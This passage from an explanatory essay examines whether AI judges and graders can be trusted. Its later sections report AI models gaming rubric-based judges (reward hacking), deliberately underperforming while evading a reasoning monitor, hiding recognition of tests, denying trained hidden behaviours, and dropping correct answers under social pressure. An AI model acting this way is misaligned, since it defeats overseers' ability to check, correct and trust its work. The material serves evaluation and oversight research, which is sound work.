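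Even this is too optimistic if the judges share a constant bias. If every judge is a point too strict, their average is also a point too strict, however many judges there are. Bassett and colleagues could correct for their jury's strictness because they had 330 human scores to compare with the jury's.

The formula applies to averages of numerical scores, but votes have the same problem. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in a thousand times. Now suppose that on 60% of questions all five give the same verdict for the same underlying reason, and on the rest they judge independently, so the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The majority is now right 86% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 16% of the time. An organisation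 that reviewed only split verdicts would miss the unanimous errors and have little reason to suspect them.

### When does another opinion add evidence?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between rival experts, and whether it matters that more people side with one of them. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, then once we know what he thinks, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong.

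In Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how much evidence the agreement adds. For two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the first judge's verdict has an 80% chance of being right, and the second judge's agreement raises that to 94%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35, and agreement raises the probability only to 84%.

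The figures for Jev are much worse. In the cases Rao and Callison-Burch selected, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's confident errors. Even if they always agreed with Jev when it was confidently right, they would be only 1.04 times (1/0.96) as likely to agree with it then as when it was confidently wrong. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that Jev's most confident verdicts are correct, at least on criteria like these and if the human labels are right.

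Jennifer Lackey objects to discounting agreement simply because people got their beliefs from the same source. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), she points out that someone can rely on another expert and still assess what the expert says critically. A scientist who accepts a colleague's result after looking for flaws differs from the guru's follower because she might have rejected a bad result. Goldman's condition can accommodate this, because her scrutiny makes her more likely to agree when the colleague is right. Similarly, agreement among AI judges isn't worthless just because they were trained on the same textbooks, since the textbooks are mostly right. An organisation has to find out how often the judges repeat each other's errors, which it can measure directly only on cases with known answers.

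### Clearer rubrics, same distance from the experts

An organisation may try to fix disagreement among its AI judges by making the rubric clearer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three developers. They had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without showing it any human verdicts. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random.

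On a set of news summaries, rewriting the rubric's contested clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the other clauses hardly changed it. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably improve (the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Judges who used the rubric with randomly chosen rewrites agreed with the experts slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

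Han and Kim suggest that the five judges agree more because they all follow the new wording. The model that rewrites an ambiguous clause has to pick one of its possible readings without knowing which the experts had in mind, so the judges agree more whether or not it picks the right one. By Goldman's test, the extra agreement adds no evidence.

They recommend using disagreement between AI judges to find unclear clauses, then asking people how to resolve them. This seems sensible, but it only finds clauses that the AI judges read differently. Most of the models in the Thai study gave the contested answers fairly similar grades. The human examiners' disagreement exposed the gap in the regulation, so an organisation should look for disagreement among people too.

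### Moral experts and the missing check

It may be impossible to check whether experts are right about moral questions, a problem Sarah McGrath raises in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). We can test a weather forecaster's reliability by seeing whether it rains, but we have no such independent check on a supposed moral expert. To test the expert's verdicts, we have to rely on our own moral judgment, which is what we hoped the expert would improve. If a panel of ethicists agrees, an outsider can't easily tell whether its members have understood something or merely had similar educations.

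One reply is that we can partly check who judges well. Goldman's paper lists several kinds of evidence about experts besides their track records, including their arguments, credentials and whether they have a stake in the answer. We can also notice when someone gets the facts wrong or contradicts herself. These checks rule out some bad judges, but two people can be well informed, consistent and impartial and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

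We could also test supposed experts on questions that are no longer controversial, such as whether slavery is wrong. Nearly everyone would pass today, so the test would barely distinguish between them. To use the result as support for their views on contested questions, we would also have to assume that good judgment on settled questions carries over to contested ones, much as we would have to assume that good performance on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

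An example from Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) suggests a better reply. Peter knows he is bad at recognising subtle sexism, so he relies on the women he lives with to point it out. His past mistakes give him good reason to trust their judgment over his own. People can apparently learn from experience who sees certain moral considerations more clearly, even without a neutral test. But Peter already agrees with the women that sexism is wrong and needs help only to recognise it, so the example is less useful when people disagree about basic values.

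McGrath's problem is less serious when an exam board sets the standard itself, or when later facts could show that a panel was wrong, as with scheming. But no later observation will settle whether ethicists were right about how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. If an AI evaluator agrees with the ethicists on that question, this is evidence that it can predict their verdicts, but the agreement supports a handover only if there is some other reason to accept those verdicts.

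## Does the evaluator hold up on unfamiliar cases and under pressure?

An AI evaluator can match the experts on last year's cases but still do much worse once people start relying on it. New cases may differ from the old ones, people may learn what kind of work it approves, and some may try to mislead it. Each of these problems needs its own test.

Suppose a bar-exam board validates an AI grader on past typed essays, and the next year's candidates dictate their answers. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to validate an evaluator and the cases it later judges. Nobody is trying to fool the grader, so the board can collect some dictated essays and compare the grader's marks with those of human examiners.

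Suppose a tutoring company runs thousands of practice essays through the grader and teaches whatever earns the most marks. Even if the tutors are honest, their students will learn to write essays that exploit the grader's mistakes. A fixed set of old essays can't reveal the effect of this optimisation pressure, because those essays don't change in response to the grader. To test for it, the board would have to let someone revise essays to raise the grader's marks, then ask examiners to mark the results without seeing those marks.

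A candidate who knows an essay is bad and wants it to pass will look for the grader's weakest point, even if ordinary essays rarely expose it. To test whether the grader resists deliberate deception, the board needs skilled people to try to get bad essays passed and report how much effort it took.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

Researchers who attack chatbots to test their safeguards often use AI judges to decide whether an output is harmful. Earlier studies found that these judges agreed closely with people on ordinary test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead tested four judges on the outputs that attacks produce. The study varied how the output was elicited (by a plain request or one of several attacks), which of four chatbots wrote it, and its topic.

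People rated each output from 1 to 5 on how far it complied with a harmful request, and outputs rated 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

The researchers compared the judges on 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them and 58% when a larger Gemma model did. For another judge, a stricter or looser threshold wouldn't have helped much, because it scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The effect of an attack also depended on which chatbot wrote the output, so testing changes of attack and chatbot separately could miss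 the worst combinations.

The paper describes its sample inconsistently. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It also reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports that higher harm ratings were rarer. It would be worth checking these shares in the published data before relying on them.

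The near-chance accuracy also applies to a narrow set of cases. The judges were older, specialised systems, and the chatbots were open models that newer ones have since overtaken. People labelled only outputs that a separate AI judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do better across all of a chatbot's outputs. It also left out any harmful output that the separate judge missed, so the study can't measure how much harm goes undetected. It does show that high agreement in ordinary validation didn't carry over to these harder cases.

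If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the flagged outputs were harmless. An attack that makes thousands of attempts and needs only one flag to succeed can therefore look successful without producing anything harmful. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Fifty attempts at one approval

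Repeated attempts cause the same problem for an evaluator that approves work. Suppose an AI code reviewer wrongly approves 2% of bad changes. If an agent submits 50 bad versions and the reviewer's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

To bring this back down to 2%, the reviewer would have to wrongly approve no more than about 0.04% of bad changes. Showing that would take a test of about 7,400 bad changes with no wrong approvals.

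The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the 2% comes from a few tasks on which the reviewer approves anything, an agent is no more likely to get bad work approved in 50 attempts at a task than in one. If the agent learns from each rejection, its chance of success within 50 attempts may be well above 64%. An ordinary record won't show which is happening, so testers should let agents attempt the same task repeatedly and count how often bad work eventually passes.

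The harm also depends on how often the agent does good work. Suppose the reviewer approves every good change and 2% of bad ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. If half of its attempts are good, only about 2% of the approved changes will be bad. If one attempt in 100 is good, about two thirds will be bad, because 1.98% of attempts are bad changes that pass (0.99 × 0.02) and 1% are good changes that pass. Retrying is therefore most dangerous on tasks the agent usually fails.

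Agents may resubmit the same work after a rejection, as some did in the study by Chen and colleagues. To discourage this, an organisation can limit the number of attempts or show the reviewer how many versions it has already rejected.

### Training against an AI judge

Training a system against an evaluator puts more pressure on the evaluator than letting the system retry, because training changes the work the system produces. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If appealing to the judge's bias is easier than improving quality, training can raise the score while quality stays flat or falls.

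In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems against a learned scoring model and found that the scores it gave kept rising after a better judge's scores had begun to fall. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, combining several scoring models in later work reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The problem persists with newer judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge marked each answer against a rubric, and the model learnt from the marks. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three leading models check whether the small model deserved the credit it had newly earned on rubric criteria. With a weak judge (GPT-4o mini), the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39%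 to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science.

A better judge therefore helped a great deal, but the rubrics were also a problem. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The reference verdicts came from AI models, which may share some of the judges' errors, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

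Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers may not reveal how it will perform in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. After being trained to imitate a stronger reference judge, the two kinds differed little on a fixed test. But systems trained against the judges that didn't reason earned rising scores from those judges and falling scores from the reference judge. Systems trained against the reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and the reference judge.

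When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that the systems had learnt to win approval they didn't deserve. GPT-4.1, which judged a public benchmark and had played no part in the training, also gave them undeserved approval. On creative writing, it preferred one small model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second AI judge can therefore miss the problem, even if it comes from a different developer.

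An AI judge's existing preferences can indicate where training will lead. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard AI judges preferred sections of academic papers written by AI to sections written by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. If the expert writing is better, as the researchers assume, training a model on these judges' preferences would make its writing worse. The researchers reversed the preference by fitting the judges' rubrics to examples of expert writing.

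In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports similar problems from commercial use. His systems repeatedly rewrote the instructions of AI agents that review contracts and kept the versions that scored best. In one case, the share of an agent's explanations that an AI judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

His largest test set had 100 cases, 19 of which he withheld from the rewriting. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 and by 10.5 points on the withheld 19, which he considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. The same kind of AI judging also determined both pass rates, so new cases couldn't show whether the agent had improved or had just learnt to meet the judge's criteria. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation: it had no independent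 check from people or other judges.

### When others disagree with the evaluator

An evaluator may also come under pressure after giving its verdict. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each supplied with an excerpt. The researchers then told the models that another assistant, specialised in the subject, had given the opposite answer without offering a reason. The models abandoned between 10.2% and 23.3% of their correct answers, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

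Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. Suppose a fraction a of the first answers is right, and the model changes right answers at rate h and wrong ones at rate b. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts out 90% accurate has to change wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones to gain anything. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time at first. It changed 26.1% of its wrong answers, which gained it 3.8 points, and 23.3% of its right ones, which cost it 19.9.

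Describing the other assistant as a specialist accounted for only part of this. When an assistant with no stated expertise disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 still abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers, compared with 5.7% when the researchers only asked it to reconsider.

Giving way can be reasonable. If a model and an independent specialist are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. But the specialist in this experiment always disagreed, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. Disagreement can also be one-sided in real use. For example, candidates who fail an exam have a reason to appeal, while those who pass by mistake don't. A grader that gives way too easily would turn correct fails into passes but seldom fix mistaken passes.

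Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions with slightly different prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned 12.6% of its correct answers and lost 8.8 points of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 abandoned only 1.4% and was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall, though it changed just seven answers. Newer models can evidently resist this pressure, but an organisation can't assume its own evaluator will.

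Telling a model to change its answer only if the excerpt supports the change also helped. Across three of the models, it reduced the number of correct answers abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped less when the disagreement came with an argument. However, in tests of 23 open models, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that measures which helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept correct answers from others. An organisation should therefore measure how often an evaluator accepts valid corrections as well as how often it keeps correct answers.

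Hiding who disagrees with an AI evaluator may not help much. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer in the prompt could change a model's answer even when the prompt named no source for it. The models were confident in their new, wrong answers, and their explanations rarely mentioned what had caused the change.

### Do people hold up better?

People give way under pressure too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as a human baseline for language models. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the 23 open models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on questions that required them to recall a fact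 without options.

These figures don't show whether people or models are more resistant. Asch's participants could see the right answer, but they also had to contradict other people to their faces. For models, the difficulty of the question seems to matter a great deal. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models. On one type of question, answers shifted towards the group's choice by 22 points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. When one of the two options was much less plausible, no model shifted by more than two points. Tang and Lin didn't test people.

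Comparisons of people and AI evaluators under other pressures have mixed results. Anthropic's paid testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than its classifier did, and they got worse as the session went on. In Wahi's tests, however, people noticed serious faults that the AI judge had scored leniently. The judge gave one program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. Wahi chose this example to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often people do better.

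Optimisation pressure probably affects human evaluators too, since Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave behind the mistakes that people miss. But nobody can ask a human examiner for 10,000 verdicts in an afternoon. A person who has rejected 49 versions of the same change will also be suspicious of the fiftieth, while an AI reviewer that sees each version separately won't be. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to optimise the same kind of work for approval from human reviewers and from an AI evaluator, allow the same number of attempts, and have a separate panel judge the results.

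### What a convincing robustness test contains

The organisation should name the shifts it will test before it sees any results, so that it can't quietly drop the ones that turn out badly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) is a partial example. It tested AI judges in eight subject areas and fixed the questions, answers and prompts before fitting any corrections to the judges' confidence. But it used only 40 questions per area, and a judge that made no mistakes on 40 questions could still have an error rate of about 7%.

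The test should also include combinations of shifts. Five ways of eliciting an output and four chatbots make 20 combinations. Ruling out an error rate above 1% in each would take about 300 cases per combination without a mistake, or 6,000 in total. Few organisations will do this for every combination, so they should start with the ones where errors would be most harmful.

An evaluator can have a low average error rate and still do badly on one group of cases. If it is wrong on 30% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and on 1% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 2.5%, which many organisations would accept. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared AI judges with people across languages and found agreement above 85% in most languages but notably lower in Igbo. An organisation should therefore set a maximum error rate for the worst group as well as for the average. If it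 tests many groups, one will look bad by chance, so it should retest that group on new cases before drawing conclusions.

The people who try to defeat the evaluator should be independent of its developer and have a reason to succeed, such as payment for each bad piece of work that passes. They should report how many attempts they made, how long they spent and what they knew about the evaluator, because their failure to defeat it is weak evidence if they made little effort. The reference verdicts should come from independent experts, because work that fools the evaluator might also fool another AI judge.

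Wahi also includes cases that no system could pass without cheating, for example because the official answer is wrong in a way nobody would guess. A perfect score then suggests that the system has seen the answers. In one of his tests, agents scored 100% when they could find stored answers and 68.1% when they couldn't.

After each repair, the evaluator needs to be tested on new cases. If a test exposes ten failures and the developer fixes those ten, the evaluator will pass the same test even if a hundred similar failures remain. Wahi's team adjusted a judge of code quality until it matched 80% of the reference scores on 15 sets of code, but it matched only 51.9% on all 54 sets. Some of that drop may be due to the reference scores themselves, because people had scored only the original 15 sets and an AI model had scored the rest.

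Repairs can also become outdated as training continues. *CARE* (2026) describes how new ways to exploit a rubric emerge as a system trains against it, and proposes rewriting the rubric each time. An organisation that expects to make five repairs needs at least six separate sets of test cases, and it should withhold the later sets from the developer until they are needed.

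## Can looking inside the evaluator make up for not being able to check it?

When nobody can check an AI grader's verdict on a bar-exam essay, the exam board can still look at how the grader reached it. An examiner who can point to the rule that decided a grade is easier to trust than one who only has a feeling about the essay. With an AI grader, the board could read the reasoning the model writes before its grade or study the computation inside the model.

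Interpretability research looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which successive layers of the network update. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or being in a test. Researchers can look for such a pattern or change it to see what happens.

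### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on test recognition, describes a common way to build one. The researchers collected activations from text about being tested and from text about ordinary use, then subtracted one average from the other:

v = (mean activation in tests) − (mean activation in ordinary use).

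For a new case with activation h, the product v · h measures how much the case resembles a test. They built 480 of these probes, one for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, and kept the best for each dataset. They also compared the probes with classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or its special characters, because a probe that does no better may be measuring only length.

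An exam board could train a probe on the grader's activations to distinguish essays that cite the good-faith exception from essays that don't. If the probe worked on new essays, the board would know that the activations represent the citation, but not whether the grade depends on it, since a model can represent the citation and still base the grade on fluent prose.

To find that out, researchers have to remove the pattern while the model is grading and see whether the grade changes. If it falls from 7 to 4, and removing a random pattern of the same size leaves it at 7, the grade depends on something in the pattern. That something may not be the citation, because essays that cite the exception are probably better in other ways too. The board should therefore also try deleting the citation from the essay, which requires no interpretability. Looking inside the model is most useful for things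 nobody can edit out of an essay, such as whether the model classifies the essay as a test of its grading.

### What the board would hope to find

An essay might reach the right conclusion about a director's authority without naming the section that decides the case. Three findings about how the AI grader handles such an essay would be relevant to deciding whether to hand grading over to it.

The board would want the grade to depend on the criteria in its standard. The grade should change a lot when the board alters the grader's representation of whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, and hardly at all when it alters the representation of how polished the prose is. If altering the representation of polish changed the grade by two points, the board would have found a bias without needing to know the right grade.

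It would also want the grader to use the same process on essays that can be checked and essays that can't. Suppose the grader checks a candidate's claim about a statute by comparing it with the statute's text, but grades the contested essay by how closely it resembles essays that earned high marks. Its record on the statute questions would then be little evidence of how well it grades the contested essay.

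Finally, the grader's internals should show no sign that it recognises a test or that it is withholding a conclusion that contradicts its verdict. It would be alarming if the grader represented the validation essays as a test and real candidates' essays as real, or if it represented the argument as wrong but wrote "acceptable" because examiners usually pass such essays.

### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is the easiest of this evidence to collect because anyone can read it, but it may not show what produced the verdict. For example, when a wrong answer in the prompt swayed models, their explanations rarely mentioned it.

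Silence about being tested is hard to interpret for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer model, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These figures show that a falling rate of mentions isn't evidence of falling recognition, though they don't show that Opus 4.6 knew at the time, because the question asked afterwards may have prompted the recognition.

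When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this finding. In one kind of test, researchers add something to a task that changes Astra's answers, and a second model tries to tell from Astra's reasoning whether the addition had an effect.

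Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed, but it remained on health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An AI grader could likewise be swayed by a candidate's confident claim that her argument is settled law, then justify the grade on other grounds. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the opinion more often than its predecessor's, so a reader of the answers would have been better informed than before.

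Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

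This control matters if an evaluator is trying to hide something. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the reasoning and looked specifically for deliberate underperformance caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well as when Astra didn't know about it. But in a hacking test, mentioning a monitor made Astra write much less, and some successful attacks came with no written reasoning.

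These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. There also seems to be a limit to what Astra can hide. OpenAI gave it maths problems that take at least 1,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly while programming. A monitor that could see all of Astra's text and actions noticed every time.

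Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about verdicts that the model can't reach without it, and Astra can do a lot without it. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of competition maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Grading may not resemble competition maths, but if it does, Astra could decide an essay's grade first and write the reasons afterwards.

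Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research recommends handing over to AIs that are as weak as possible at reasoning nobody can see. AI development may be heading the other way. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI has concluded from the decline that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning.

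### Finding a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that tested whether such methods could expose a model's hidden aim. The researchers taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

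Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the objective, using methods that included reading the model's internal features, provoking it to behave in revealing ways and searching its training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model questions, with no access to its internals or training data.

The exercise shows that outsiders with full access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence for interpretability alone, because the successful teams could also search the documents used to train that objective into the model. The exercise tested only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it can't show how often auditors would report one in a model that has none.

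Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have since introduced a more direct way to read a model, the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

which is how much a small change in the activation at that layer changes the final layer, at the same point in the text or later. They average this over many positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and translating the result into vocabulary gives a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it ever produces them.

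While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read faulty code, the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour it had concealed. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, because it shows that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. In a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, like the one in the 2025 exercise, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

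The lens has limits that would matter for an exam board. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences after they suppress the representations that the lens picks out. A grader's preference for polished prose might be automatic too. The lens could then show a careful assessment of the legal argument but fail to detect that this preference had added two points to the grade.

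### How do these methods do on unfamiliar data?

Successful examples of a method don't show how often it would miss something. To measure that, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model that recognises tests without saying so but marks its answers in a way they can count. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on more than 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's written reasoning.

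The symbol appeared more often the more closely a prompt resembled an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. When the prompt said that the harmful requests were an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers to them.

The researchers then tried to predict from the model's activations whether the symbol would appear. They used ten probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original model, so none could learn what § meant. None was consistently better than chance.

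Gurnee and colleagues showed that the lens can reveal recognition, not that it always does, so this is consistent with their results. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it is a trained habit and appeared in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. But Donnelly and colleagues consider their model an easy case because it relies on such obvious cues. An exam board that found no sign of test recognition with these methods would have learnt very little.

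Probes can also appear to work for the wrong reason. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that benchmark questions tend to share a layout, so a probe may detect the layout rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested. A board would have the same problem if all its validation essays were typed and all its real ones dictated. The paper covers only one small model and the simplest kind of probe.

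Research on lying has run into a similar problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models prompted to give false answers to trivia questions. The detectors did well, and better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to each have a hidden behavior and deny it. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her words into French, but claims not to know her gender when she asks.

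The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. For the three detectors that don't read written reasoning, median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors the judge because the researchers had chosen models that reveal their hidden beliefs in their reasoning.

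Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that its grader is misreporting its view of an essay. If a detector catches 85% of lies and clears 85% of honest answers, an all-clear reduces that chance to about 4%. If both rates are 65%, the chance falls only to about 12%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may already be useful alongside other audit tools, but that they can't support a claim such as "this model doesn't have that goal" with 95% confidence.

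Published figures for probes can also be too high for mundane reasons. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 study whose probe had caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Some of these failures can probably be fixed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes for deception in Google's Gemma 3 models failed because their training examples were too narrow. After training on more varied writing styles, the probes gave a deceptive output a higher deception score than an honest one about 98% of the time, even in styles absent from their training. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie, and the models Cooney and colleagues trained to deny their behaviour differed from the prompted ones in more than style.

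### Does the transfer problem come back?

Greenblatt raises the main objection to relying on any of this. He points out that developers who want to use a method that doesn't depend on behaviour presumably have to test it on cases where behaviour reveals the answer, and then need some reason to think it also works on the cases they care about. A lie detector validated on trivia has a record only on lies that people can check, just as an AI grader has a record only on essays that people can check.

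Cooney and colleagues describe an even tighter circularity in testing lie detectors. Researchers need a model that says one thing and believes another, but showing what the model believes is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of the models believed anything different from what they said.

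The best reply is that it may be easier to show that a grader handles contested essays the same way as settled ones than to show that it grades them accurately. Checking accuracy requires the right grades, which may not exist for contested essays, but the board can check for the same handling without them by running the grader on both kinds of essay. In an invented example, removing the grader's representation of "the cited rule supports the conclusion" lowers the average grade by 3.0 points on 200 settled essays and by 2.9 on 200 contested ones, while removing random patterns changes neither average.

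That would be real evidence for transfer, but the same process can be right for one kind of case and wrong for another. Nineteenth-century physicists may have reasoned about the aether in the way that had served them well elsewhere. A grader that predicts what examiners will conclude, instead of judging the essay, would also use the same process on both kinds of essay. The board would have to know what the process is and that it stays the same, and have an argument that it suits contested essays.

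Current findings support the reply only in part. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. So the representations a model uses to report its thinking also seem to guide its silent reasoning. Another encouraging result is that a classifier Canavan and colleagues trained on comparisons of numbers could also pick out malicious computer commands, although it worked much less well on a smaller model. Neither experiment compared how an evaluator reaches its verdicts on checkable and uncheckable cases.

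Researchers could test whether they can make that comparison. They could train one grader to apply the same rule to every essay and another to switch to a different rule on contested essays, then ask auditors who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The researchers would know each grader's mechanism because they put it there, even on essays that have no right grade. This answers only part of Greenblatt's objection, because a switch that researchers build deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training, and the models that were supposed to be lying show that training doesn't always produce the mechanism its designers intended.

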